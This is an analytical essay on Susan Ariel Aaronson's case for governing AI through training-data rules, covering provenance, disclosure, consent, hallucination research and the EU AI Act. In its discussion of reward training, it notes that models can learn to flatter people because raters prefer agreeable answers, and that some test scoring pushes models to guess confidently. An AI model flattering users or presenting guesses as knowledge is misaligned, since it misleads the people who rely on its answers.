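# Susan Ariel Aaronson's argument that governing AI starts with governing data

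## What Aaronson claims and how she came to it

Susan Ariel Aaronson, a research professor of international affairs at George Washington University, argues that governments that want to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) should pay far more attention to the data that goes into it. She founded the university's Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub, which compares how countries regulate data, in 2019, according to her Balsillie School profile. She is also a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and George Washington University lists her as a co-principal investigator at TRAILS, the federally funded Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society.

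Aaronson came to AI from trade. According to her CV (2025), she earned a doctorate in economic and business history, then wrote books on the history of American trade policy and on human rights in trade policymaking. By 2015 she was writing about why trade agreements had failed to secure the free flow of information online. Her early work on AI therefore deals with data that crosses borders, and she focused on what data sets contain only later.

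A few terms recur in her work. *Data governance* covers the laws, institutions and technical practices that decide how people and organisations create, collect, store, use, share and delete data. Aaronson (2024) points out in *Data Governance Is Not Ready for AI* that no international definition exists. She uses a World Bank list of four tasks: strategic planning, making rules and standards, enforcing them, and gathering the evidence needed to improve them. *Training data* is the text, images and other material from which an AI model learns. A *large language model* (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from very large amounts of text to process and produce language. Developers get much of that text by *web scraping*, or automatically copying material from websites, usually in bulk. *Provenance* is the record of where data came from and how it has changed since.

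### AI as a trade issue

Aaronson linked AI to data rules in April 2018 in *Data Minefield?*, a short essay for CIGI. She argued that AI applications need huge volumes of data from many sources in many countries. For example, someone who asks a translation app for the best *pommes frites* in Paris relies on other people's searches and on databases elsewhere. Many of these data flows accompany a commercial transaction, directly or indirectly, so she counted them as trade, which trade agreements govern. She concluded that "AI is a trade policy issue" and that no nation can regulate it alone.

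Aaronson also made a more practical point in the essay, that governments were signing away powers in trade agreements. In December 2017 the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), among 11 Pacific countries, was the only international trade agreement with explicit, binding rules on the data flows that feed AI. It made free flow of data the default and required members to set minimum privacy rules. It prohibited laws that force firms to keep data on local servers (data localization) and stopped governments from requiring firms to disclose source code. In talks on a new North American agreement, the United States wanted to extend the source code rule to algorithms. Aaronson saw that a government might want to inspect an algorithm because it suspects discrimination or disinformation, and that a trade agreement could prevent this. Such agreements do allow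 exceptions for privacy, public order and similar aims, but only where a restriction is necessary and distorts trade as little as possible. She thought policymakers needed much more clarity about when they could use these exceptions.

She judged the European Union's approach the most balanced because it tried to promote AI while keeping people's trust that the law would protect their personal data. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), then about to take effect, would let people opt out of advertising tailored by algorithms and contest significant decisions algorithms made about them. She also suggested that developing countries with large populations could make firms pay for their citizens' data, which would redistribute some of the gains from AI.

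The claim that no nation alone can regulate AI is too strong if read literally. Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023 on data protection grounds and lifted the ban after OpenAI made changes. Aaronson herself recorded this episode in *The Data Governance Gaps*, her slides for a talk that October. A single country can evidently set conditions for an AI product within its borders. It has much less say over how firms gather data elsewhere, and Aaronson's later work depends only on this narrower point.

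### Why data is unlike other traded goods

Seven months after the essay, Aaronson (2018) published a full paper, *Data Is Different*, in which she asked whether trade law suits data at all. She revised it for a journal in 2019 and again for a Cambridge University Press volume, where it appeared as *Data Is Different, So Policymakers Should Pay Close Attention to Its Governance*.

She opens with two consumer firms: Stitch Fix, which uses stylists and AI to choose clothes for its customers, and Strava, where runners and cyclists compare their performance. Neither could succeed without a fairly free flow of data across borders. The chapter gives seven reasons why this flow is unusual as trade. One data flow may yield a good, a service or both. Buyer and seller need not be in the same place. When millions of people download the same song, the same data crosses borders repeatedly within nanoseconds,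 so officials struggle to tell imports from exports or determine whose law applies. Some flows involve no transaction. Many kinds of data are public goods in the economists' sense, which governments ought to provide and regulate, and restricting them can slow growth and innovation. All of the data moves over the internet, a shared platform. Finally, much of it is personal, and the people it describes do not control it.

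Aaronson's April essay relied on the premise that AI's data flows are "essentially traded" because so many of them accompany a transaction. But by November she was citing a US Department of Commerce finding that three of the four types of cross-border data flow have no link to a transaction, and conceding that some flows are hard to describe as traded. This change weakens the case for leaving data to trade negotiators and strengthens the case for rules designed for data, which she came to favor.

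She also considered the common comparisons of data to oil, capital, labour, property and infrastructure. She found them all inadequate for personal data, which is "a by-product of our thinking, actions and simply living", but thought two could still help policymakers. Governments that think of data as infrastructure may be more willing to plan for it. The comparison with labour suggested a model for an international institution. Industrial countries once feared a race to the bottom on working conditions, and the members of the League of Nations set up the International Labour Organization to find common ground. She wrote that data might need a similar body if the World Trade Organization (WTO) could not do the job.

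Her proposals come in five steps:

1. Each country writes a national data plan that opens most public data, protects personal data, and settles who may control data and earn money from it.
2. Governments agree on a way to give people more voice and more control over their data.
3. They clarify when a country may restrict cross-border flows, so that exceptions do not spread.
4. They decide which practices distort trade in data and deserve a ban. Censorship and internet shutdowns are her main candidates, since no trade agreement on data flows mentioned them.
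5. They limit how countries may retaliate against one another.

Aaronson wanted countries to make national plans first and then work toward *interoperability*, which lets them keep different rules as long as those rules work together. She also insisted on public involvement, because people give up personal data for free services without really understanding the exchange, and she thought a data-driven economy could not last without their trust.

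Nearly all of this concerns access to data, control over it and its movement, and almost none of it would help a regulator judge whether a particular data set is any good. One case in the Cambridge chapter does bear on data quality. Zimbabwe agreed to send a database of its citizens' faces to CloudWalk, a Chinese start-up whose facial recognition system had been trained on Chinese faces and needed a wider range. Aaronson used the case to show why developing countries need data protection strategies. It is equally about training data, because the company filled a gap in its system's training data with personal data from abroad.

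Four years later, she checked how many governments had written the plans she was calling for. In *A Future Built on Data*, Aaronson (2022) examined 51 countries and the European Union and found ten national data strategies. All ten covered public data and personal data in private hands, but none covered proprietary data, which firms own and keep to themselves. She found that seven named trust as an aim by searching the texts for words such as "trust" and "reliable", and she acknowledged that translation might have hidden some cases. A word search can show what governments wanted to promise publicly, but it provides little evidence of whether anyone trusted them.

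In the 2022 paper, Aaronson also softened her 2018 advice that every nation should have a data plan. She called such strategies important but "not essential", since Brazil, Canada, Russia and the United States had none and were still major players in data-driven industries. She also wrote that AI would probably come to rely less on large pools of data, and that some analysts considered the accuracy and diversity of data important as well as its quantity.

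### The turn to training data

Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, led Aaronson to emphasize data quality in her argument. In June 2023 she published *How to Regulate AI? Start With the Data* in Barron's, the American financial magazine. The article doesn't discuss trade agreements. She wrote that many AI developers treat data as an afterthought. They struggle to assemble data sets large enough to reflect the real world, then fail to clean and check them properly, and few disclose what they used. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the data behind a prominent AI system is complete, consistent or accurate, or where it came from. Her main example was C4, a widely used collection of scraped web text, and she directed her recommendations to the US Congress.

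During Donald Trump's first presidency, Aaronson wrote in an opinion article for the South China Morning Post that training data should be up to date, complete and correct, both for accuracy and to avoid discrimination. In 2023 she made this concern central to her case. She now focused on regulating what a data set contains and how a developer got it, whereas in 2018 she had focused on regulating the flow of data between countries. She also addressed domestic legislators and financial regulators instead of trade officials.

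Aaronson kept the international side of her argument, and in her 2024 essay she tied it to the quality of training data. Data sets for LLMs are global, so a developer who wants one that is accurate, complete and representative of the world needs data from many countries. Meanwhile, governments were restricting access to large pools of data in the name of national security. She warned that without shared international rules, developers will find it harder to build good data sets, AI applications may go on making serious mistakes, and people may lose trust in the technology. The effect on training data gives AI regulators a better reason to care about cross-border flows than the claim that data is a kind of trade. There is some tension in her position, because the privacy and consent rules she favours also keep data out of training sets, which can make a data set less representative even as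 it becomes more lawful.

Aaronson has continued to write about trust and personal data. In a later article, *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China's AI Strategy*, she and Moreno argued that American leadership in AI begins with protecting Americans' personal data.

### How strong the claim is

"Start with the data" could mean that data governance is one useful way to govern AI, that nobody can govern AI without it, or that it would be enough on its own. Aaronson plainly does not believe it would be enough. "There is no one perfect recipe for AI governance," she wrote in the Barron's article. Her October 2023 slides list data as one of five things that policymakers might be trying to govern, along with the technology's gravest risks, such as autonomous weapons; liability for harm; particular uses, such as therapy or legal advice; and firms' business practices.

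She often states the modest version outright. In 2023 she called data governance "clearly an effective way to regulate AI". Four months later, in the slides, she called it effective if policymakers can deal with the gaps in it. In 2024 she described it as a tool that policymakers were neglecting. The example she gave in Barron's is an odd fit. She pointed out that the European Union and more than 30 other countries give people a right not to be subject to automated decisions without explicit consent. That right shows that data protection law can reach AI, but it governs what an organisation does with a finished system, not what the system learned from. She also offered no evidence of how well the right works.

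It is harder to tell whether Aaronson thinks data governance is *necessary* for governing AI. Her firmest claim that it is appears in the South China Morning Post, where she wrote that "no nation alone can govern AI without interoperable policies to govern data" and added that governments must also hold firms to account for misusing data. Her more recent wording is looser. She opens her 2024 essay by stating that there is no AI without data, but closes by warning only that good data sets will be "harder" to create without shared rules.

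In the best-known line of the Barron's article, Aaronson wrote that data "is the key ingredient for every type of AI". She was describing what AI is made of, and did not say that data governance is the key ingredient of AI governance. That would not follow, because a regulator can test a finished product, or make its maker liable for harm, without controlling everything that went into it. Her argument for governing data first also needs the premise that faults in the data become faults in the AI that regulators cannot easily find or fix later. She outlines this premise when she writes that incomplete or inaccurate data can lead to bias, propaganda and misinformation, and that nobody can check the data's accuracy without knowing its provenance.

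## Provenance, quality and consent in training data

Aaronson argued for that premise at length in *Data Disquiet* (2024), a CIGI paper on the data behind chatbots. As in the Barron's article, she argues that a chatbot's reliability depends on its data, which outsiders cannot judge without knowing its provenance. She objects that web scraping misses many people and takes material from others without their meaningful consent. She therefore expects better rules on data to reduce the harm from chatbots. If outsiders knew more about the data, she writes, "we could limit hallucinations and improve these models". *Hallucinations* are false statements that a model presents as fact.

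Aaronson calls her method qualitative and discusses only governments that took specific steps on scraping, LLMs or generative AI. She acknowledges that they do not represent the world's governments by income, geography or expertise in LLMs, a warning she also gave in *Data Dysphoria* (2023), an earlier working paper on the same issues. Examples chosen this way can show that particular governments overlooked something, but not that a rule on data made any chatbot more reliable. Aaronson does not compare models built on well-documented data with models built on poorly documented data, and she relies on technical research by others for how data affects a model.

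### What one scraped data set contained

Aaronson's most detailed evidence about scraped data concerns C4, a data set for training models that Google filtered from text bots had copied from 15 million websites. The Washington Post examined it with the Allen Institute for AI. In the Barron's article, which TRAILS republished, Aaronson reports that the Post found material from sites selling pirated or counterfeit goods, large amounts of personal data, and about 200 million instances of the copyright symbol. She mistakenly calls C4 a "large learning model". In *Data Disquiet* she adds that its top three sources were Google's patent site, Wikipedia and Scribd, a subscription-only digital library.

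These findings are stronger evidence about permission than about quality, since a pirated textbook may be accurate. The figure of 200 million is a count of copyright symbols. One work can carry several symbols, and a work with none can still be protected, so the figure does not show how much of C4 required permission. But the investigation does support Aaronson's point about provenance. Journalists could find the pirated material because C4 is open to inspection, and they could not have done so with a secret data set.

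### How much developers disclose

Secrecy has become normal among the largest developers. Aaronson compares two OpenAI papers. In 2018 the company named its main source, BooksCorpus, and described it as more than 7,000 unpublished books in genres such as fantasy and romance. Anyone could use that name to look into whose books these were. GenLaw, a group that studies generative AI and the law, traces the collection to Smashwords, a website for self-published e-books. In its 2023 paper on GPT-4, OpenAI said only that it had used publicly available data and data licensed from third parties. It cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding further details.

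Within a few months, Meta also became less open about its training data. It reported that 67 percent of the data for its first LLaMA model came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 15 percent from C4, and 4.5 percent each from GitHub and Wikipedia. For LLaMA 2, it disclosed the amount of text but described the sources only as a new mix of publicly available data.

Later evidence shows Aaronson was right about disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general models behind products such as chatbots. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41, though part of the fall may reflect a harder test, because the team replaced more than half of its indicators and made others stricter. Developers scored lowest on disclosing the properties of their data, which cover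 its size, its mix of languages and subjects, and whether outsiders can obtain or reproduce it. They scored somewhat better on disclosing how they acquired it. The table gives the share of available points each company earned.

| Developer | How it acquired data | Properties of the data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
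| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |
| *Average* | *31%* | *15%* |

Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing more, but IBM's full marks suggest that companies withhold this information largely by choice.

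Disclosure remained thin in 2026, even though California and the European Union by then required developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, could find no summary published under the European law by OpenAI, Google or xAI. Of the five summaries they reviewed from other developers, four passed, and the one from the small Swiss team behind the Apertus model got top marks. OpenAI has since published a statement under the Californian law. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reports that the statement lists broad categories, such as public internet sources, licensed data, synthetic data and user data, but does not tell copyright holders whether their work was included. Developers of models that anyone can download often disclose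 little more. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

### What provenance can and cannot establish

Even if every developer published its sources, an outsider would have to take the list on trust. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish documents that describe a data set from access to the data itself, which might mean the whole set, a sample, or the ability to ask whether it includes a given text. They explain that questioning a finished model is a poor way to check the documents, because a model can memorise a passage and never reproduce it, and similar passages often appear in several sources. A model's answers also cannot show whether the people in its data gave consent. Checking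 the documents usually requires access to the data, or a complaint from someone who knows that the description is false.

Developers know less about their data than Aaronson's argument might suggest. GenLaw points out that nobody can read every item in a data set of this size, so its creators choose whole sources and filter them automatically. They rarely test how a particular choice affects the model, because training a new model for each comparison would cost too much. Orr adds that a list of contents does not explain why a developer included one source and rejected another, so it gives people little basis for contesting the decision.

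Aaronson's claim that nobody can check the accuracy of data without knowing its provenance is too strong, because a researcher who has the data can check a statement in it against a reliable reference without knowing where the statement came from. Provenance is more useful for judging material in bulk, since nobody can check billions of sentences individually. It matters far more for consent, which depends entirely on where the data came from and the terms on which it was obtained.

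### Accuracy, completeness and representativeness

Aaronson usually asks for data that is "accurate, complete and representative" and treats these as parts of one goal, but they are separate properties, and improving one can make another worse. The glossary in *Data Disquiet* does not define the three terms.

Data is accurate if the statements in it are true and current. Scraped text captures the internet at one moment, so it goes out of date, and developers struggle to spot falsified material in such a large collection. But accuracy is the wrong test for much of a language model's training data. The romances and fantasies in BooksCorpus were useful to OpenAI as examples of English prose. GenLaw similarly argues that no single standard of "good" data suits everything people expect from the same chatbot, which includes answering factual questions, inventing stories and giving advice.

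A data set is complete if it contains everything its purpose requires. Aaronson quotes a warning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that developers may choose data because it is available, even when other data would suit the task better. She also cites research for Mozilla by Stefan Baack, who noted that Facebook and The New York Times block Common Crawl from their pages. Common Crawl's archive is therefore missing a good deal of the web.

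Aaronson's most original point about quality is that scraped data can only be as representative as the web itself. "One can only scrape the World Wide Web that exists," she writes, "not the Web we wish to see." She cites the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications, which reported in 2022 that 34 percent of the world's people had never used the internet. In Africa only 40 percent were users, against 80 to 90 percent in Europe and the Americas. Cleaning the data cannot add people who wrote nothing online. These figures also understate the problem, because many users read but seldom write, and Orr cites research showing that web crawlers can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions.

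A developer first has to decide what the data should represent. A faithful sample of what people believe would include their mistakes in proportion to how common they are. For LLaMA 2, Meta instead gave extra weight to the most factual sources to increase the model's knowledge and reduce hallucinations. This deliberately made the data less representative of the web, and probably made it more accurate.

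### Whether bad data causes hallucinations

Aaronson opens *Data Disquiet* with a bereaved Air Canada customer. In 2022 he asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares, and it told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying his ticket. He did, but the airline refused. In 2024 an adjudicator held the company responsible for the chatbot's mistake and ordered a partial refund.

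The case is weak evidence for her argument about data. She does not say what the chatbot had learned from, or even whether it used an LLM. The airline might have loaded an old policy into it, or a model might have garbled a correct one. The customer also got his money without anyone investigating the data, because the airline was liable for the answer whatever its cause.

Her general claim is more cautious than this example. She attributes hallucinations to incomplete, inaccurate or unrepresentative data "and/or incorrect assumptions made by the model". However, she makes these causes part of her definition of hallucination, which excludes any others, and she does not explain what a model's assumptions are or how much they matter.

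Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reach a different account. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI, which has an interest in explanations that do not blame its data, but their central result is a mathematical proof that readers can check. They consider *pretraining*, the stage at which a model learns patterns from a huge body of text, and assume that this text contains no errors at all. They then use the model as a judge of truth. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and the test mixes true statements with random false ones in equal parts. If the model judges badly, it must also be giving too much probability to falsehoods, and it will sometimes produce them. Roughly,

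error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the true frequencies at the chosen threshold. For a birthday, 364 dates are wrong and one is right, so V/E is tiny. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small as well. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore make some up.

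A person's birthday can't be inferred from other facts about them, so a model can learn it only if the date is in its training data. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20 percent of birthday questions wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

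This partly supports Aaronson. A data set that rarely mentions a fact is incomplete, and a researcher with access to the data could count rare facts and predict where a model would invent answers. But more accurate sources would not fix this, and no realistic data set will repeat every obscure fact many times. Other errors have little to do with the data. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through problems in steps, reliably gets such questions right. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two had similar training data and infer that V3 failed because it was a poor model for the task.

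They also explain why hallucinations persist after later training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 percent chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores encourage guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests that the team reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". If tests deducted nine points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more than 90 percent sure. That remedy changes the scoring without changing the training data.

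Aaronson's account best fits the errors that models copy from their training data. Kalai and colleagues accept that models repeat such errors and list this as one of several causes of hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives data a larger role, arguing that flaws in it guarantee some hallucination and that incentives to guess make the problem worse. There is less agreement about whether hallucinations can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarizes a proof by Xu and colleagues that every LLM will hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could avoid hallucinating by answering a fixed list of questions and otherwise saying that it does not know. Better data would probably make chatbots more accurate, but Aaronson has not shown that it would improve accuracy more than better scoring or better models would.

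### Synthetic data and training by reward

Developers now rely less on scraped text than when Aaronson was writing. *Synthetic data* is computer-generated material used to supplement or replace real data. Aaronson doubts that it solves the problem she raises, because developers usually keep it secret too. She also cites Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who found that training a model on another model's output causes "irreversible defects" as the original range of content disappears.

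Synthetic data makes provenance harder to establish. A developer can disclose that a model wrote a passage, but a reader who wants to know whose work the passage draws on must also find out what that model was trained on. If its training data included little from people in rural Africa, its output is unlikely to fill that gap. Consent is also harder to trace, because the synthetic text has no human author to ask.

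*Training by reward*, or reinforcement learning, is a bigger change. Developers score a model's answers and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Wan and colleagues observe that such methods are shifting attention away from text scraped from the internet. The model's behaviour then depends partly on who or what scores the answers. Human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, according to research cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*. A model can learn from their scores to flatter people, even if every document in its pretraining data is true.

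Reward can also correct errors that a model copies from its data. Kalai and colleagues report that later training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. So Aaronson's premise that such faults are hard to fix later is true of only some of them. She could extend her argument by counting raters' judgments, scoring rules and practice problems as data that developers should document. In *Data Disquiet* she concentrates on scraping, and a full list of scraped websites would not include this other data.

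### Consent, permission and payment

People can object to the use of their data on several grounds, including privacy law, which protects the person the data describes. Aaronson notes that most privacy laws allow organisations to process personal data under specific conditions. Consent is only one of these, so using data without it is not necessarily illegal. Her stronger point is that consent to AI training is rarely meaningful. People wrote their posts without knowing that a developer might use them for another purpose. A company that scrapes the web has no direct contact with these people and would find it hard to notify them. They would also find it extremely difficult to prove that a model had learned from their data.

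Copyright permission comes from the owner of a work, who is often not its author. The Associated Press licensed part of its archive to OpenAI for a fee. Aaronson says such deals pay media companies but not their journalists. A licence can also cover an article full of personal details without anyone asking the people it describes. Some countries, such as Singapore, let developers copy protected works for data analysis without permission.

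Unpaid contributors to open websites may have no claim under either body of law. Aaronson's example is Reddit, a discussion site where volunteer moderators run the forums. In June 2023 Reddit began charging outside developers for access to its data, because it wanted payment from businesses that used its pages to build services such as chatbots. The charges cut moderators off from applications they used for their work, and moderators also felt that managers were ignoring their contributions. On June 12 the moderators of thousands of forums began a protest.

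The moderators' protest shows that a website and its contributors can have opposing interests. Reddit could sell access to conversations that its users had written and its volunteers had moderated. The protest does not show that the moderators objected to AI training itself, since it was directed at Reddit and was in large part about the loss of their tools. Aaronson asks whether AI developers should pay such sites and whether contributors should get a share, and she found no country that had addressed either question. A consent form would not settle these questions, because they concern how to divide the gains.

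### What happens when people refuse

When people can refuse to let their data be used for training, some will, and this affects the quality of the data. Aaronson cites a 2023 count by Originality.AI, which found that 306 of the 1,000 most popular websites blocked OpenAI's crawler. The Guardian and the BBC were among the organisations that had moved to block such crawlers. When reliable news sites withdraw, the remaining text may become less accurate as well as less complete.

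The effect of consent on representativeness depends on who refuses. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 writers belong to a minority. If half of them opt out and only a tenth of the other 900 do, the data set keeps 50 minority writers and 810 others, and the minority's share falls from 10 percent to just under 6 percent. If both groups refused at the same rate, the data set would shrink but the shares would stay the same. Groups with good reason to fear misuse of their data might well refuse more often, and a model would then learn least from some of the people Aaronson most wants it to represent.

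A developer can delete telephone numbers and home addresses from training data and lose little that a language model needs. Meta went further for LLaMA 2 and tried to remove data from sites known to hold a lot of personal information about private individuals. This also discards whatever else those people wrote there.

Aaronson recognises this conflict but gives no rule for resolving it. She reports that blocked sites make Common Crawl unrepresentative, and she warns that creators who feel exploited could hoard their work, leaving "less data for everyone to use". Yet she ends by asking for data sets that are accurate, complete and representative, and for chatbots that protect personal data and the owners of creative work. Payment might persuade some people to take part, though it would favour the few rich companies whose control of data already worries her. Developers could give more weight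 to data from members of a group who agreed, but those members may differ from the ones who refused. The disclosure she recommends would at least help users see the gaps if developers had to report which sites and groups had opted out.

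## Gaps in data rules and her proposals to close them

Few laws require developers to report such gaps, because most governments regulate data one kind at a time. They have privacy laws for personal data, copyright and trade secret laws for proprietary data, and open-data laws for what the state collects. In *Data Disquiet*, Aaronson calls this governing data by type. She argues that it does not suit AI, because developers mix all these kinds in one data set. She wants governments to move "toward data governance by objective", which means deciding what the whole data set should achieve. It should be accurate, complete, representative, transparent and accountable.

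Suppose a nurse writes a forum post that describes a patient, copies two paragraphs from a newspaper and gets a drug dose wrong, and a developer then scrapes the post. Privacy law may protect the patient and copyright law may protect the newspaper, but neither deals with the wrong dose or with whether the data includes nurses in poorer countries.

Some governments already set objectives for data in limited areas. Canada requires that the data behind automated systems its government buys be relevant, accurate, up to date and traceable. Officials can work out which data is relevant because each system has a definite task, but a regulator would struggle to define "complete" data for a general-purpose chatbot. Governance by objective also can't replace the older rules, since a patient's right to privacy doesn't depend on how representative the data set is.

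Scraped data also comes from many countries. In August 2023 twelve data protection authorities, including Australia's, warned in a joint statement that websites must protect personal information from unlawful scraping. But no international rule settles whether a company in one country may scrape sites in another.

### Counting data rules in 68 countries

Aaronson's Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub has tried to measure governments' progress on data governance. In *DataGovHub Paradigm for a Comprehensive Approach to Data Governance*, Aaronson, Struett and Zable scored 51 countries and the European Union on 26 yes/no indicators, sorted into six groups. Later reports covered 68 countries and the EU. The team averaged the answers within each group, then averaged the groups, so a country with every indicator would score 100.

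| Group | Indicators | Example | Points for each "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 4 | National AI strategy | 4.2 |
| Regulatory | 5 | Personal data protection law | 3.3 |
| Responsible | 4 | AI ethics framework | 4.2 |
| Structural | 5 | Personal data protection body | 3.3 |
| Participatory | 4 | Public consultation on personal data | 4.2 |
| International | 4 | Binding trade agreement on data flows | 4.2 |

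Under this method, a country gains more from publishing an AI ethics framework than from passing a privacy law.

In the first report the United States came 18th of 52, just behind Norway. By the fourth report it still lagged far behind the other members of the G7 group of rich democracies, according to George Washington University's *New Report Finds the U.S. Has A Lot of Catching Up* (2024). It had no federal data protection law and no agency devoted to protecting personal data. It did well on responsible AI, thanks to President Biden's executive order on AI and the new US AI Safety Institute. But a "yes" in these reports can quickly go out of date, as it did when President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

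Aaronson and her colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't show whether governments enforce their rules, and they ask readers not to treat the scores as a ranking of quality or effectiveness. They note that the data protection laws of China and Malaysia restrict companies but not the government, a difference that a yes/no answer hides. The university was less careful in 2024, when it announced that citizens of the top-scoring countries can generally trust that their data is protected. To support that claim, the Hub would need evidence on investigations, fines, regulators' budgets and whether companies changed their practices.

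The project's work on public consultation comes closest to measuring what governments do. Most governments in the fourth report had asked for comments on their data policies, but George Washington University reports that only four listened and responded.

None of the 26 indicators covers the provenance or quality of training data, so a country could score 100 without any rule about either. The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub has since begun to revise the indicators. In its *Data Governance Mapping Consultation*, the Hub asks which aspects of data governance are useful when developers create, test and deploy AI, and which indicators are out of date.

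Aaronson explained the revision in a talk on July 29, 2025, hosted by the Balsillie School, a Canadian university centre, and titled *Data Governance is not Meeting its Potential to Govern AI* (2025). She said that AI was changing quickly, that more people recognised that enforcement was inadequate, and that existing rules missed some data useful for AI, such as creative content on Reddit or Instagram. The title implies that data governance could do more to govern AI than it does, a more modest claim than that AI governance depends on it.

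The Hub includes an indicator only if at least one government is adopting the policy. China meets a new indicator because it lets firms count data as an asset or liability. The requirement keeps the comparison realistic, but it hides any gap that every government shares. If no country requires representative data for chatbots, for example, none loses points for the omission.

### How little AI rules say about data

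In her November 2024 essay *Data Governance Is Not Ready for AI*, Aaronson argues that governments have left data governance and AI governance "disconnected". She writes that Biden's executive order mentioned data 76 times but included little about how to govern it beyond protecting personal data and intellectual property. In November 2023, 18 countries agreed on a non-binding plan for testing the safety of advanced models, but the plan did not focus on data either.

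She credits China, which came only 21st in the Hub's first comparison, with doing more than any other country to link the two. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies that offer it to the public to use lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal data. Companies must also take effective steps to improve the truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of training data, which is an example of governance by objective. Aaronson cites critics who find the requirements vague, onerous or impractical. The same rules require AI output to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese regulator's idea of truthful data may differ sharply from hers.

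In April 2025 she went further, saying that only China had policies to create transparent data markets and value data as an asset, while the United States and the EU had "limited policies on data", according to George Washington University's *Data Governance and Valuation as it relates to AI Development* (2025). This is hard to reconcile with her own Hub's ranking of the EU as ninth of 69 ten months earlier.

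Her 2024 essay also lists the EU's AI Act among the laws that say "relatively little about data". She wrote that the EU would "soon finalize" its rules, although the Act had been in force since August. Her description is also wrong for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Article 10 requires developers to examine where their data came from, how they prepared it, what is missing from it and whether it is biased. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. This wording is very close to Aaronson's own, and she had quoted a similar passage from the Act's preamble in *Data Disquiet*.

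She is more accurate about the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Article 53 requires their developers to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. The official template for the summary asks large developers to name the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, measured by amount of content. These rules don't require developers to make the data accurate or representative. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) describes the summary as a list of copyright-protected data, but the summary must cover all training content.

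The EU has since postponed the stronger of the two articles. Under the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, the rules for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and complains that the EU has only given itself more time.

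The duty to summarize training data took effect on schedule for new models in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Europeans can therefore demand to know roughly what a chatbot learned from, but the Act's only standard for data quality does not yet apply.

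### How competition between countries weakens data rules

Aaronson thinks many officials care more about their country's competitiveness in AI than about the tedious work of negotiating shared rules. She uses the term *AI nationalism* for policies that aim to build up a country's own AI industry, sometimes at the expense of others.

Governments can help AI developers by relaxing copyright. Japan's 2018 law lets developers copy works without permission for data analysis, provided that they are not copying to enjoy the work and do not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. In May 2023, Japanese officials said they would also not enforce some forms of copyright, hoping to encourage generative AI. Singapore's 2021 copyright exception covers both commercial and non-commercial use. Developers who cannot get permission in one country may be able to train their models in another, which gives other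 governments a reason to offer the same terms.

These examples don't show one government loosening its rules because another did. Japan passed its law four years before ChatGPT appeared. The UK government proposed a similar exemption, then reconsidered after a parliamentary committee warned that it could reduce the arts to mere "inputs" for AI. Creative industries can evidently push a government away from looser rules.

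Governments also keep data from foreign competitors. Aaronson reports that China restricts the export of "important data" without clearly defining it. The EU is building shared pools of data for European organisations to exchange, and one of its commissioners said European companies would have priority in using European data. Rules that force companies to store data locally can also strengthen the largest cloud providers, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because they can most easily absorb the cost. These policies make it harder for developers to assemble data that represents the world. However, Aaronson calls her cases selective and incomplete, and says most countries have not adopted AI nationalist policies.

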